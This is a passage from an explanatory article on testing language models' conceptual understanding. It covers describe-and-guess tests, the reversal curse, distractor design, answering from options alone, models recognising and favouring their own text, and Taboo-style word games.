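"The Reversal Curse" tested GPT-3 on invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, director of *A Journey Through Time*. GPT-3 was first trained further on short sentences about them, some with the name first and others with the description first. Each group covered 30 facts, with 30 paraphrases of each fact. GPT-3 was then asked for the description given the name, and for the name given the description.

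| Order in training | Correct when asked in the same order | Correct when asked in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

Only the top row is relevant to guessing. After training on sentences that began with the name, GPT-3 never produced the name from the description, and it gave the right name no higher probability than a random one. More paraphrases and larger models made no difference.

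Berglund and colleagues found a milder version of the same result with real people. GPT-4 could name a parent of a well-known celebrity 79% of the time. Given the parents it had named, it could name their child only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts at each question. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not say who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. The problem disappears when the fact is in the prompt, but a guesser doesn't have that advantage because masking has removed the name.

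In a later paper, *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on invented family trees, so they knew exactly what the models had read. Having read only "A is the father of B", a well-trained model could name the son of A more than 95% of the time, so it had learned how "father" and "son" are related. Its accuracy fell sharply when a question put the two people in the opposite order from the training sentence. Zhu and colleagues conclude that such failures come mainly from reading and writing only from left to right, not from a poor grasp of the relation.

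Seeing a fact in both orders during training helps a model a great deal. But according to *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024), even trillions of words of training text do not show every fact in both orders, because of Zipf's law, by which a few items in a language are very common and most are rare. A rare fact may appear in only one order. School physics is covered much better, since glossaries, quizzes and crosswords constantly put the description of gravity before the name. This may be one reason GPT-4 almost never failed in self-play.

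The effect of the reversal curse on a describe-and-guess test also depends on the question format. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when the questions followed the order of the source text and 74% when they reversed it. With multiple choice the disadvantage vanished, and nine of the 13 models did better on the reversed questions. Letting GPT-5 reason before answering cut the gap in free recall from about nine points to two. A model that fails to name a concept unaided may therefore still recognise the name in a list. Anyone scoring free answers would do well to repeat the failed items as multiple choice before concluding that the model lacks the concept.

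The research on reversal also affects what a right guess means. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examined models that had largely overcome the reversal curse through training that hides parts of a sentence and has the model fill them in from the words on both sides. On the invented celebrities, this training raised accuracy in the reverse direction from almost zero to 45% for one type of model and 86% for another. Accuracy fell back to zero when the name was never hidden and the models therefore never had to predict it.

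They then compared the models' internal activity for a fact with the activity for its reverse. If the model had stored a single fact that it could use in either direction, the two patterns should have been similar. They were far apart, and in one type of model the step from a fact to its reverse looked no different from a step to an unrelated fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues take this as a sign that the model keeps a separate entry for each direction. They tested fairly small models on artificial facts and did not rule out a more complicated connection between the entries. But if larger models work the same way, a model can pass the test by looking up a description under "gravity" and later looking up "gravity" under that description, without a single concept that connects the two.

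Separate entries would also make the fission and fusion swap easier to detect. A mistake in only one entry would produce a wrong guess, so the model would pass its own test only if it made the same mistake in both directions. Popular misconceptions are harder to detect, because people write them down in both orders.

### How far one pass should move a belief

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, puts these considerations together. The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose a model that understands a concept passes the test 98% of the time, with the remaining 2% due to bad masking and similar accidents. Suppose a model that doesn't understand it still passes 90% of the time, thanks to familiar phrases and easy options. An observer who starts out undecided, at 50%, and then sees a pass should believe in understanding with probability

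(0.98 × 0.5) / (0.98 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.5) ≈ 0.52

The pass raised the belief by two percentage points. A failure would have lowered it much more, to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.10), or about 17%, because on these assumptions failures are five times as common without understanding as with it.

Ten passes would raise the belief to about 70% if they were independent, but runs on the same concept with the same model are not, since they all use the same parameters. A test that a model without understanding passed only 30% of the time would help more, because a single pass would raise the belief from 50% to about 77%.

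## Passing through telltale words and easy answer options

The last calculation assumed that a model without understanding would pass 90% of the time. The real figure depends largely on which words the tester masks and which wrong options they offer.

### Clues that survive masking

Masking hides names, but other words can identify a concept just as clearly. A siren that drops in pitch as the ambulance passes is the standard example of the Doppler effect, and a guesser can learn that association without knowing why the pitch drops. Similarly, the formula *F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*² identifies gravity as clearly as Newton's name does.

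The masked text on inertia in *The Stochastic Parrot on LLM's Shoulder* contains subtler clues besides its textbook wording and stock examples. The words "law of" still come before one placeholder, and few concepts on PhysiCo's list have a law named after them. The grammar is also a clue, since another placeholder comes just before "of their bodies", where "inertia" makes sense but "laser" and "lever" do not.

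A tester who masked all of this would have little text left. Instead, the tester can forbid the describer from using the telltale words, as in the party game Taboo.

### A word-matching program as a baseline

A simple program can measure how often such clues are enough to identify the concept. It stores a reference text for each concept, such as an encyclopedia entry, counts the words that the masked description shares with each text, and picks the option with the highest count. A better version gives rare words more weight, commonly log₂(*N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of reference texts and *n* is the number that contain the word. With 52 texts, a word found in all of them has a weight of 0, a word found in 13 has a weight of 2, and a word found in only one has a weight of 5.7. If "force" is in 13 entries and "tablecloth" is only in the entry on inertia, a match on "tablecloth" adds almost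 three times as much to an entry's score as a match on "force".

Such a program understands nothing, so its score is a rough estimate of how often the test can be answered correctly without understanding. A model's score of 96% would be weak evidence of anything more than word association if the program got 90%, and much stronger evidence if it got 40%, though the model could still be using subtler associations than shared words.

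PhysiCo's researchers report no word-matching baseline for their self-play game, and no other published describe-and-guess study seems to have run one. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Before the Word*, came closest, using three small models and descriptions of 200 objects that left out the objects' names. The baseline averages the static embeddings of the words in a description, which are fixed lists of numbers that represent each word before a model takes context into account. It then ranks the right name among ten others by similarity. For every model and every type of description, the model's internal states at some stage of processing ranked the right name higher than this baseline did, so they contained more than an average of the separate words. But this comparison tested internal states, so it doesn't show how many of the models' actual answers word matching could have produced.

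### One description with distant and close options

The wrong options matter as much as the clues. The table compares the inertia text's opening phrase, "resistance of any physical object to a change in its state of motion", with short definitions of seven concepts on PhysiCo's list. The definitions were invented for this example.

| Option | Short definition | Words shared with the phrase |
|---|---|---|
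| Inertia (right answer) | The tendency of an object to keep its state of motion | object, state, motion |
| Laser (distant) | A device that emits a narrow beam of light | none |
| Nuclear fission (distant) | The splitting of a heavy nucleus | none |
| Vaporization (distant) | The change of a liquid into a gas | change |
| Acceleration (close) | The rate of change of an object's velocity | change, object |
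| Friction (close) | The resistance to motion of an object sliding over another | resistance, motion, object |
| Fictitious force (close) | An apparent force on an object in an accelerating frame | object |

With the distant options, the program picks inertia, which has three shared words to the runner-up's one. A person who had forgotten most of their physics could also pick inertia, because it is the only option that has anything to do with moving objects. With the close options, inertia and friction tie.

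The guesser now has to use the claim in the rest of the text that the missing quantity belongs to the object itself and does not depend on its surroundings. That rules out friction, which depends on the surfaces in contact, and a fictitious force, which depends on the observer's frame of reference. The example of passengers lurching forward in a braking car no longer identifies the answer, since textbooks also use it for fictitious forces. Even with close options, the tester would also have to remove the sentence about objects at rest, because it is so firmly tied to inertia.

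PhysiCo never offered magnet as an option beside gravity. This makes sense for the grid tasks, which used the same lists of options, because two shapes moving toward each other could illustrate either concept. A good description of gravity mentions mass, though, so the two are easy to tell apart in words. Magnet would therefore have been a fair and useful wrong option in the self-play game, and leaving it out made the game easier. The concepts also range from optics to nuclear physics, so in many lists the wrong options were probably only distantly related to the right answer.

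### The Generative AI Paradox

An early study of language models showed how much the wrong options can matter. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) starts from a remark by the physicist Richard Feynman, "What I cannot create, I do not understand", and proposes that today's models can create things they do not understand. For a task *t*, with *g* for performance at producing answers and *u* for performance at understanding them, the hypothesis is

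*g*(human, *t*) = *g*(model, *t*) ⟹ *u*(human, *t*) − *u*(model, *t*) > ε

where ε is a reasonably large margin. In words, a person who produces answers as well as the model does should understand them clearly better.

The researchers measured understanding partly by having models choose the right answer from a list. They used 13 language datasets, covering dialogue, reading, summaries and common sense. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote answers, which paid online workers judged. Both the models and the workers also did a multiple-choice version of the same task. On ten of the 13 datasets, at least one model beat people at writing answers but lost to them at choosing. On seven, both models did.

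The figures for human writing came from the datasets' reference answers, so different people did the writing and the choosing. The study therefore compares models with people in general, although a strict test of the hypothesis would follow the same individuals across both tasks. The workers often preferred GPT-4's answers to the human ones for their length, style and detail.

The researchers found a similar gap with images. People matched a caption to the correct one of two images 93% to 100% of the time, depending on the dataset, while the best models did so 85% to 88% of the time. But Midjourney made the images and other models chose between them, so the result is weak evidence about whether a single model understands its own output.

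On XSUM, a dataset of news articles with one-sentence summaries, GPT-4 chose the right summary 100% of the time when the wrong options were easy and 19% of the time when they were hard. People remained consistently accurate. The easy wrong options were summaries of unrelated articles. GPT-4 wrote the hard ones from a copy of the article in which up to two names or similar details had been replaced with others from the same article.

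GPT-4 had written the hard wrong options itself, while a person had written the right answer. With five or fewer options, a score of 19% is below chance. Confusion alone would only lower a model's score to chance, so something about the wrong summaries probably attracted GPT-4, plausibly its own style. The drop shows that a perfect score against easy options can hide a serious weakness, but some of the drop may be due to who wrote the options.

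The researchers also questioned models about their own text. In the XSUM version, a model wrote an article from a given summary and then had to pick that summary from a list. This is close to a describe-and-guess test, with a news story in place of a concept. The researchers kept only articles that people had judged correct. The models still made frequent errors, and did worse than people who read the same articles. The researchers assumed that people would be almost perfect on text they had written themselves, but did not measure this.

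Its examples from stories are less convincing. GPT-4 wrote about three friends, Bob, Allen and Chris, who build a house after years of "sketching designs". Asked how many times Bob sketched the house, it answered once, and the researchers counted this as an error. They also marked it wrong for inferring from the story that the plumbing went in after the walls, because builders usually do it the other way round. A careful human reader might give either of GPT-4's answers. The researchers deliberately chose simple questions that GPT-4 got wrong, so the examples don't show how often it fails.

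The study also includes an exception to its hypothesis. GPT-4 was often better at checking its sentences than at writing them when they had to follow strict rules, such as having ten words with "soft" as the third, "beach" as the seventh and "math" as the last.

Results for later models are mixed. In *GuessBench* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash produced an acceptable picture of a requested object built in the video game Minecraft 80% of the time, but identified only 40% of the builds in the benchmark. However, it was not identifying its own pictures, and a recognisable picture is a lenient standard. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found that models were better at judging answers than producing them. On one set of problems, GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Opus judged proposed answers correctly 93% to 96% of the time, but scored 26 and 8 percentage points lower, respectively, when listing the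 acceptable answers themselves. *The Future of Facts* (2026) also describes models as usually better at checking than producing, and notes that the 2023 study used a different class of task.

Whether models are better at producing or at recognising probably depends on the task. Producing is hard when a model must list every acceptable answer, and recognising is hard when it must pick the right summary from several that differ by a single name. In a describe-and-guess test, both steps are easy if the other options are very different from the concept described.

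### Naming a word from someone else's description

In the reverse-dictionary task, a model reads a definition and names the word. Someone else wrote the definition, so the model gets no help from its own phrasing. It usually gets no list of options either, so it can't find the answer by elimination.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave the task to 15 open models. The prompt contained 1 to 48 examples of a description followed by its word, then a new description, such as "a small very thin pancake" for a crepe. Most of the material came from a database of 1,854 concrete objects. Answers had to match the name or a listed synonym exactly. Accuracy rose quickly with the first three examples and levelled off at about 12 to 24 examples. Without any examples, it averaged about 25% lower than with 24, so some failures came from not recognising the task.

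LLaMA2-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters, named the correct concept for 74% of a separate set of 200 descriptions written by people. An older language model trained specifically for the task scored 43%. Larger models generally did better. These results are good evidence that models can name a concept from an unfamiliar description without a list of options.

Recognising a concept from its description is weaker evidence that models follow what the description claims. When Xu and colleagues put the words of each description in random order, accuracy fell by only 18%. "Wolf domesticated a the of descendant" is still enough to suggest a dog. The fall shows that word order contributes something, but most of the accuracy comes from the words alone. Concrete objects may be especially easy to guess from the words in their definitions. In physics, meaning often depends on word order, since "force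 causes acceleration" and "acceleration causes force" contain the same words.

The examples in the prompt can also mislead. In a follow-up with the larger LLaMA3-70B, *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) paired a description with an arbitrary symbol and then asked about the same description. When this pairing was the only example, the model repeated the symbol instead of naming the object. Examples should therefore not include the description under test.

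In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared free naming with multiple choice on the same words. They collected 1,503 English and 903 Chinese words, many of them rare, and had a model paraphrase the dictionary definitions so that the tested models could not just recall an entry. Six open models each got 21 attempts at every word. Each model failed to name 15% to 29% of the English words in any attempt, but could usually pick them out of four options. For example, Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" all 21 times when given a definition of unilateralism, but chose "unilateralism" whenever it was an option.

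Among the English words that the models never named and that had a clear multiple-choice result, the models recognised 11.2 for every one they did not. Xia and colleagues then replaced the wrong options with ones whose definitions had the most words in common with the definition shown, giving rare words more weight. These closer options made the test harder and the ratio fell to 5.7 to 1, but the models still recognised most of the words.

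They also replaced the right answer with a wrong word that fitted the definition fairly well. Across both languages, models consistently chose this decoy 28% to 41% of the time. A model that picks a word at random and sticks to it would choose the decoy about 25% of the time. With the right answer restored, models chose it 48 to 61 percentage points more often than they had chosen the decoy. Part of that gap may reflect real knowledge of the word, but part arises because the right word fits the definition better, which a guesser could notice by comparing the options.

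When Xia and colleagues added rarer words such as "muntjac" (a small deer) and "tenesmus" (a medical symptom), the models recognised an even larger share of the words they couldn't name. The wrong options for a rare word tended to come from distant subjects, so a model could eliminate them without knowing the word. A describe-and-guess test of an obscure concept therefore needs wrong options from the same field as the concept.

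Failures in free naming also need careful interpretation. Three annotators checked 640 of the English words that at least one model had failed to name, and a majority judged that the definition singled out the intended word in only 330 cases. Many wrong answers may therefore have been reasonable. Given the first letter, the models named 62% of the English words they had missed, compared with 11% when they had another 20 tries without it. The result held for the 330 clear definitions. Xia and colleagues could not tell whether the letter helped the model produce a word it had already identified or narrowed a search through its vocabulary.

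### Answering from the options alone

A model may be able to choose the right option without the description. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, gave models the options without the questions for 11,990 four-option questions from a Ukrainian examination for judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 38.3%, well above chance. Always choosing the longest option, or the one with the most words, scored at most 30.1%, so length explained little of this. Some wrong options aren't worded like law. For example, the options for a question about what a child under 14 may do independently include the legal phrase "minor everyday transactions" and also "various everyday transactions", which isn't legal language.

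Ovcharov then removed the questions that Haiku could often answer blind and tested other models on the remaining 8,128. A model that favours one position in the list can score above chance without reading anything, so the table also gives the score each model would get from its position preference alone.

| Model | Correct from options alone | Expected from position habit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 25.0% |
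| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | 25.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2% | 28.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.4% | 24.7% |

Llama 3.1 8B chose the first option 92% of the time, and that option happened to be correct slightly more often than the others. GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not favour the first option and were getting real information from the options. Filtering the questions with a weaker model had not protected the test from stronger ones. Ovcharov looked for signs that models had memorised the published questions and found none that explained the scores.

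Other benchmarks have the same weakness. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) trained a model on the options alone and reached 87% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. On MMMU-Pro, which asks about images and has ten options, it reached 51% without the image or the question. The options therefore contain clues to the correct answer, though these results don't establish that a model relies on those clues when it can also read the question.

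A model can also use relevant knowledge to choose the right answer from the options alone, so this is not always a sign of a shortcut. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives the example of a list containing Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might take a shortcut and choose the can because it is the only drink, or it might infer that the question was probably about recycling. Step-by-step reasoning seems to help less when the question is missing. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) found that it raised accuracy in 27 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark with the question, but in only 15 of 36 without it.

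The format of the options determines how serious the problem is. On LEXam, another legal benchmark, Ovcharov found no leak, because the options were references such as "i and iii" to statements in the missing question. Describe-and-guess tests are safer than the judges' exam in this respect because their options are bare names like "inertia" and "laser", which are neither true nor false by themselves.

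Even when the wrong options are close in meaning to the right answer, the guesser can still sometimes find the answer without the description. If a tester takes the right answer and adds its three nearest neighbours, the right answer is the concept most closely related to all the others, and the guesser might pick it for that reason alone. The tester can check by giving the guesser the same lists without any description, in several orders. A score well above the 25% expected by chance means the lists need changing.

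## Recognising one's own writing is a different ability

Even with careful masking and well-chosen options, the guesser in self-play may still get help from familiar wording, because the same model wrote the text it reads. Experiments on authorship recognition test how well models recognise their own writing.

A model may be able to name the concept in a description without being able to tell who wrote it, or the reverse. Suppose ten models define inertia in the same twelve words. Each can name the concept from that sentence, but none can tell which of them wrote it. Suppose instead that one model opens every answer by complimenting the user. It could recognise its own description by the compliment, even if the tester had masked so much of the rest that nobody could name the concept.

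### Security questions for language models

In *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) adapted the security questions that companies use to check a customer's identity, such as "What was your kindergarten teacher's name?" They tested ten models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, in three steps.

1. Each model wrote 500 questions whose answers should help it tell its own replies from another model's. The researchers removed duplicates and drew 300 questions per model.
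2. All ten models answered the questions without learning their purpose. The researchers discarded answers that named a model or its maker.
3. Each model saw a question with two, three or five answers, one of them its own, and had to pick the one it had written. The order of the answers varied, to offset position preferences.

Some questions asked for something arbitrary, such as an invented entity with three unusual powers, so the answer depended only on the model's habits. Others gave a model no way to recognise its own answer. One asked how often the letter "e" occurs in a sentence, and every model that counts correctly gives the same number.

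A model guessing at random would pick its own answer 50% of the time from two answers, 33% from three and 20% from five. To compare these settings, the researchers assumed that a model gives each answer a score with some random noise and picks the answer with the highest score. Other models' answers have an average score of 0 and its own have an average of *X*, so *X* measures how well the model recognises its own answers. If *X* is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the model picks its own answer about 76% of the time from two and 49% of the time from five. When the results were converted to *X*, the three settings agreed closely for many of the models.

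On a few questions, some models recognised their own answers more than 90% of the time. But at most five models exceeded 70% accuracy on any one question, and models did no better on questions they had written themselves. Success often depended on habits of phrasing. When answers were limited to 100 words, Claude 3 Opus recognised its own 82% of the time if they began with a preamble, and 62% of the time if they contained neither a preamble nor a refusal.

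When choosing between their two answers, Opus picked its own about 88% of the time, while GPT-3.5 picked its own about 30% of the time. Random guessing would have given 50%, so GPT-3.5 could tell the answers apart but usually picked Opus's as its own. Most models ranked the others' answers in roughly the same order, which resembled public leaderboards, and the pattern changed little when the researchers asked the models which answer they preferred. Davidson and colleagues concluded that models look for the "best" answer, regardless of who wrote it. They conjecture that training on human ratings may be the cause, since it teaches a model to produce answers that people rate highly, and a highly rated answer then looks like its own.

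A shared preference for better answers doesn't fully explain the results. If Opus and GPT-3.5 had both always chosen the better answer, their accuracies would have added up to 100%, but they added up to 118%. The extra 18 points could come from recognition, telltale openings, or each model's preference for its own style.

### Why the results conflict

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) reported more success. Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 summarised news articles, and each then had to pick out its own summary from a pair in which the other was by another model or a person. All three scored above the 50% chance level, and GPT-4 reached 73.5%. The models found human summaries the easiest to tell from their own, but Llama 2 could not distinguish its summaries from those of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. All three were less accurate when judging a single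 summary, and only GPT-4 still did clearly better than chance. After further training on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both exceeded 90% accuracy on pairs, so the texts contained usable clues that the models had missed before that training.

Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, found almost no recognition in ten newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and another 100 of about 500 words. The models then had to name the author of each text from a list of all ten, and were right between 10% and 11% of the time, where chance is 10%. For the longer texts, 97.7% of their guesses named a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written only 40% of the texts. GPT-5 sometimes ruled out "gpt-5" as a product that did not exist yet. The task therefore also tests whether a model can identify its own name, so a model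 could recognise its own style and still answer wrongly.

A second task avoided the names by asking "Did you write this?" Average accuracy was 82.1% for the short texts and 72.3% for the long ones, below the 90% that a model would get by always answering no. That comparison is less damning than it looks. A model that recognised all its own texts and wrongly claimed a fifth of the others would score 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%. The F1 score is more informative. It combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of its own texts that the model finds):

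F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The imaginary model would have an F1 score of 53%, and one that always answered yes would have 18%. None of the ten models reached 30%, so any ability they had to recognise their own writing was weak at most.

In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) ran several test designs on the same models to try to explain the disagreement. They used up to 21 models and four kinds of text: summaries, conversation, answers to safety-related questions, and computer code. For single texts, they gave a model's own writing and other models' writing equal weight, so always answering yes or always answering no would score 50%.

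Differences in quality had a large effect on accuracy. The researchers measured each model's strength by its Elo rating, which summarises people's votes between pairs of answers. In pairwise tests, a lead of 100 rating points over the other author was associated with about 15 percentage points higher accuracy. Models did very well against weaker authors and fell below chance against stronger ones, as GPT-3.5 had against Opus. The table gives the estimated accuracy against an author of equal strength. Chance is 50% in both columns.

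| Model | Two texts side by side | One text at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.0 80B | 78.4% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.0% | 51.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 72.2% | 61.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.0% | 60.1% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 51.5% | 49.9% |
| Average of all models tested | 59.9% | 54.0% |

Some recognition therefore remains after allowing for strength, but it depends heavily on the model and the format. A model shown two texts has more evidence because it can compare their styles directly. Gemini 2.5 Pro would appear to recognise its own writing well in one design and very poorly in the other. However, equal ratings do not guarantee that two particular answers are equally good, and St. Amand and colleagues did not control for length or correctness.

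St. Amand and colleagues cite an experiment by Ackerman and Panickssery in which Llama 3 8B recognised its own texts less well once the texts had similar lengths. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) reports that the base version of the model, which had not been trained as a chatbot, did poorly in the same experiment. The recognisable style may therefore come largely from chatbot training.

Two other studies tested whether models are better at spotting machine-written text when they wrote it themselves. *I know myself better, but not really greatly* (2025) found such an advantage in the six models it tested. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) compared three generations of models and found no general advantage, though four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Llama 3.3 70B, did significantly better on their own text. Neither task requires a model to tell its own text from another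 model's, so a model could succeed by recognising machine-written text in general.

Even when a model's answers about authorship are no better than chance, its internal activity may still differ between its own text and other text. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) trained a simple classifier on that activity to identify a model's own news summaries, and found usable signals throughout the network.

### Preference for one's own text

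Language models often grade other models' work, and many give their own texts higher marks than human graders do. Panickssery and colleagues suspected that this happens because the models recognise their own writing. In their experiments, the better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them, and the relation was nearly linear. When they attached false author labels to one set of summaries, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 preferred whichever summary carried their own label. The labels had no clear effect on a second set, and the researchers did not control for the summaries' quality.

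*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) proposed familiarity as a simpler explanation for self-preference. It measured familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model gives each next word a high probability. The models gave low-perplexity texts higher marks than people did, whether or not the models had written them. A model's own text tends to have low perplexity for that model, so the model would favour it even without recognising it.

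Later evidence suggests that authorship plays a role. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) still found favouritism when it compared only the most predictable texts, and the favouritism was stronger for texts that the judge recognised as its own. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that labelling identical texts as the judge's own or another's changed their scores, which familiarity cannot explain. St. Amand and colleagues trained a model to claim another model's writing as its own, and it then ranked that writing about one place higher when judging. However, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) traced part of the reported bias to judges' uncertainty rather than real favouritism, because the same uncertainty appears in comparisons that do not include the judge's own text.

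A guesser names a concept and does not grade the description, so this preference does not directly raise a self-play score. It matters when a model grades the descriptions. *NeoN* (2025), a study of new Polish words, had GPT-4o compare model-written definitions with human ones. GPT-4o chose the model-written definitions more often than human annotators did, but the annotators knew which definitions came from a model, which may have made them harsher on those. This preference could also lead a guesser to choose wrong options written in its own style, as may have happened with the false summaries in *The Generative AI Paradox*.

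### Does familiar wording help the guesser?

Familiar wording could help a model guess the concept even if it can't identify who wrote the text. Suppose model A always illustrates inertia with the tablecloth trick, while model B uses the trick to illustrate friction. If A's description relies on this example, A will guess inertia and B may guess friction, though both can explain the physics correctly.

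Bayes' rule shows why it helps a guesser to share the describer's habits. If all the options are equally likely, the best guess is the concept *c* with the highest P(*t* | *c*), the probability that the describer would write the text *t* about *c*. A guesser with exactly the describer's habits has the right probabilities, so no other guesser can do better on average. Real models may fall short of this because of the reversal curse.

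To measure the effect, a tester would have each model guess from three descriptions of the same concept: its own, another model's and a person's. All three should follow the same instructions and have similar lengths, and whoever masks them should not know who wrote which. The options should be close enough in meaning to keep scores away from 100%. With two models, the advantage of reading one's own text is

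½ [(*s*ᴬᴬ + *s*ᴮᴮ) − (*s*ᴬᴮ + *s*ᴮᴬ)]

where *s*ᴬᴮ is the score when A describes and B guesses. If one model simply writes clearer descriptions or guesses better, the difference adds equally to both brackets and cancels out. The human descriptions show whether models find machine-written text easier in general.

No published study appears to have run this control on masked descriptions of concepts. PhysiCo's scores on Wikipedia definitions mostly fit the familiar-wording hypothesis but do not test it. The nearest evidence comes from word games. In *Clembench* (2023), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played Taboo in all four pairings of describer and guesser, scoring higher the sooner the guesser found the word.

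| Describer | GPT-3.5 guesses | GPT-4 guesses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 72.0 | 62.6 |
| GPT-4 | 93.6 | 76.2 |

The formula above gives an own-text advantage of ½ [(72.0 + 76.2) − (62.6 + 93.6)], or −4 points. GPT-3.5 did much better with GPT-4's clues than with its own, so the describer's skill mattered far more than familiar wording. The scores cover only games that ended without a rule violation, which were between 39 and 56 of the 59 games in each pairing, so they could hide a small advantage.

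Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) came closest to the full design in *Don't Say It!*, where models guessed the same words from descriptions written by themselves, by other models and by people. They used only ten words, which they acknowledge is too few for firm comparisons between models. In *Codenames as a Benchmark for Large Language Models* (2024), which uses a game of one-word clues, GPT-4o lost 16% of games when it guessed from its own clues and 10% when Gemini 1.5 guessed from them. These results show no advantage for a model guessing from its own text, but Gemini may simply be the better guesser.

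An advantage does appear when descriptions depart from ordinary language. Lupu, Willi and Foerster (2025), in *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind*, built two simple programs that give and interpret hints using different tables of word similarity. With a wide range of hints, each program interpreted its own hints very well, but most games between the two ended in misunderstanding. Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, found that when models invent their own shorthand for pictures, pairs of the same model understand each other better than mixed pairs. Ordinary descriptions of school physics leave little room for such private associations. Tests that forbid the usual words or allow only a few words probably leave more, so the control matters more for those tests.

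## Stricter versions: forbidden words, another guesser and machine-checked results

A tester can make the describe-and-guess test harder to pass without understanding. They can forbid the most obvious words, give the description to a different guesser, or have the model describe something a computer can check, such as a piece of code.

### Forbidden words

In Taboo, the describer may not use telltale words, whereas masking hides them after the model has written them. *Clembench*, a collection of word games for testing language models, includes a version of Taboo that a model can play with itself.

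The describer receives a target word and three related words, and must write a clue for the target without using any of the four, or parts or variants of them. The guesser reads the clue without a list of options and names one word. If the guess is wrong, the describer sees it and writes another clue, up to a limit of three guesses. A program called the Game Master passes messages between the players' separate conversations and checks that both follow the rules. A correct first, second or third guess scores 100, 50 or 33 points, and a game with three wrong guesses scores 0. If a player uses a forbidden word or replies in the wrong format, the Game Master stops the game and it gets no score.

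In one game, the describer had to describe "street" without using "road", "asphalt" or "drive". It wrote "A place where cars and people share the same space", and the guesser answered "street" at once, for 100 points.

*A Third Paradigm for LLM Evaluation* (Schlangen, Hakimov and colleagues, 2025) includes part of a less smooth game, in which Meta's Llama-3.1-405B played both roles. The target was "ugly", and the forbidden words were "displeasing", "despicable" and "unattractive". The describer's clue began "Something that is not pleasing to the eye", and the guesser answered "eyesore". The guess was reasonable, because "something that is" suggests a thing rather than a quality. The clue also gets round the ban on "displeasing" by using "not pleasing". The original instructions forbid parts of the related words, so "pleasing" arguably breaks the rules, but the Game Master accepted it.

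The choice of forbidden words matters as much as how strictly the program enforces the ban. *Clembench* picks them at random from a thesaurus, which lists synonyms rather than associations. For "gravity", a thesaurus would list words like "seriousness" and "solemnity", and banning those would leave the describer free to mention mass, attraction and a falling apple. To test physics concepts, it would be better to ban the words that let a word-matching program find the answer.

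People who played this version of Taboo scored 80.5 on average and finished every game, according to Schlangen and colleagues. In self-play, GPT-4 scored 76.2 and GPT-3.5 scored 72.0, excluding games that the Game Master stopped. If those games counted as zero, the scores would be 72.3 and 50.0. Most of this larger gap between the models therefore comes from how well they follow the rules, which has little to do with understanding the words.

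Rare words were harder. GPT-3.5's score fell from 86.7 for the most common third of the target words to 56.7 for the rarest third, and GPT-4's fell from 83.3 to 73.7. The describer, the guesser or both may be weaker on rare words, but a self-play score doesn't show which.

Newer models score nearly as well as people on these games. In 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini averaged 82.2 on four of them, including Taboo, and people averaged 86.9. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) ran the collection on models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, and compared the ranking of five models on the games with their rankings on other tests. It used Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings order every pair of models the same way and 0 if they agree on half the pairs. For LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers, τ was 0.60, so the rankings agreed on eight of the ten pairs. For BrowseComp, a test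 of finding information on the web, τ was 0. Nemotron-3-Ultra came third in the games but 91st on LMArena. The games seem to measure something that the other tests don't, though five models are too few to be sure. The overall score also includes games that don't involve describing concepts, and it rewards reliable rule-following.

Forbidding certain words makes it harder for a model to pass by using a few telltale ones, and the guesser can't work by elimination because it has no list of answers to choose from. But the ban doesn't reveal errors that the describer and guesser share. For example, a model that has swapped the meanings of "fission" and "fusion" can still guess both words correctly from its own descriptions.

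### What a different guesser can reveal

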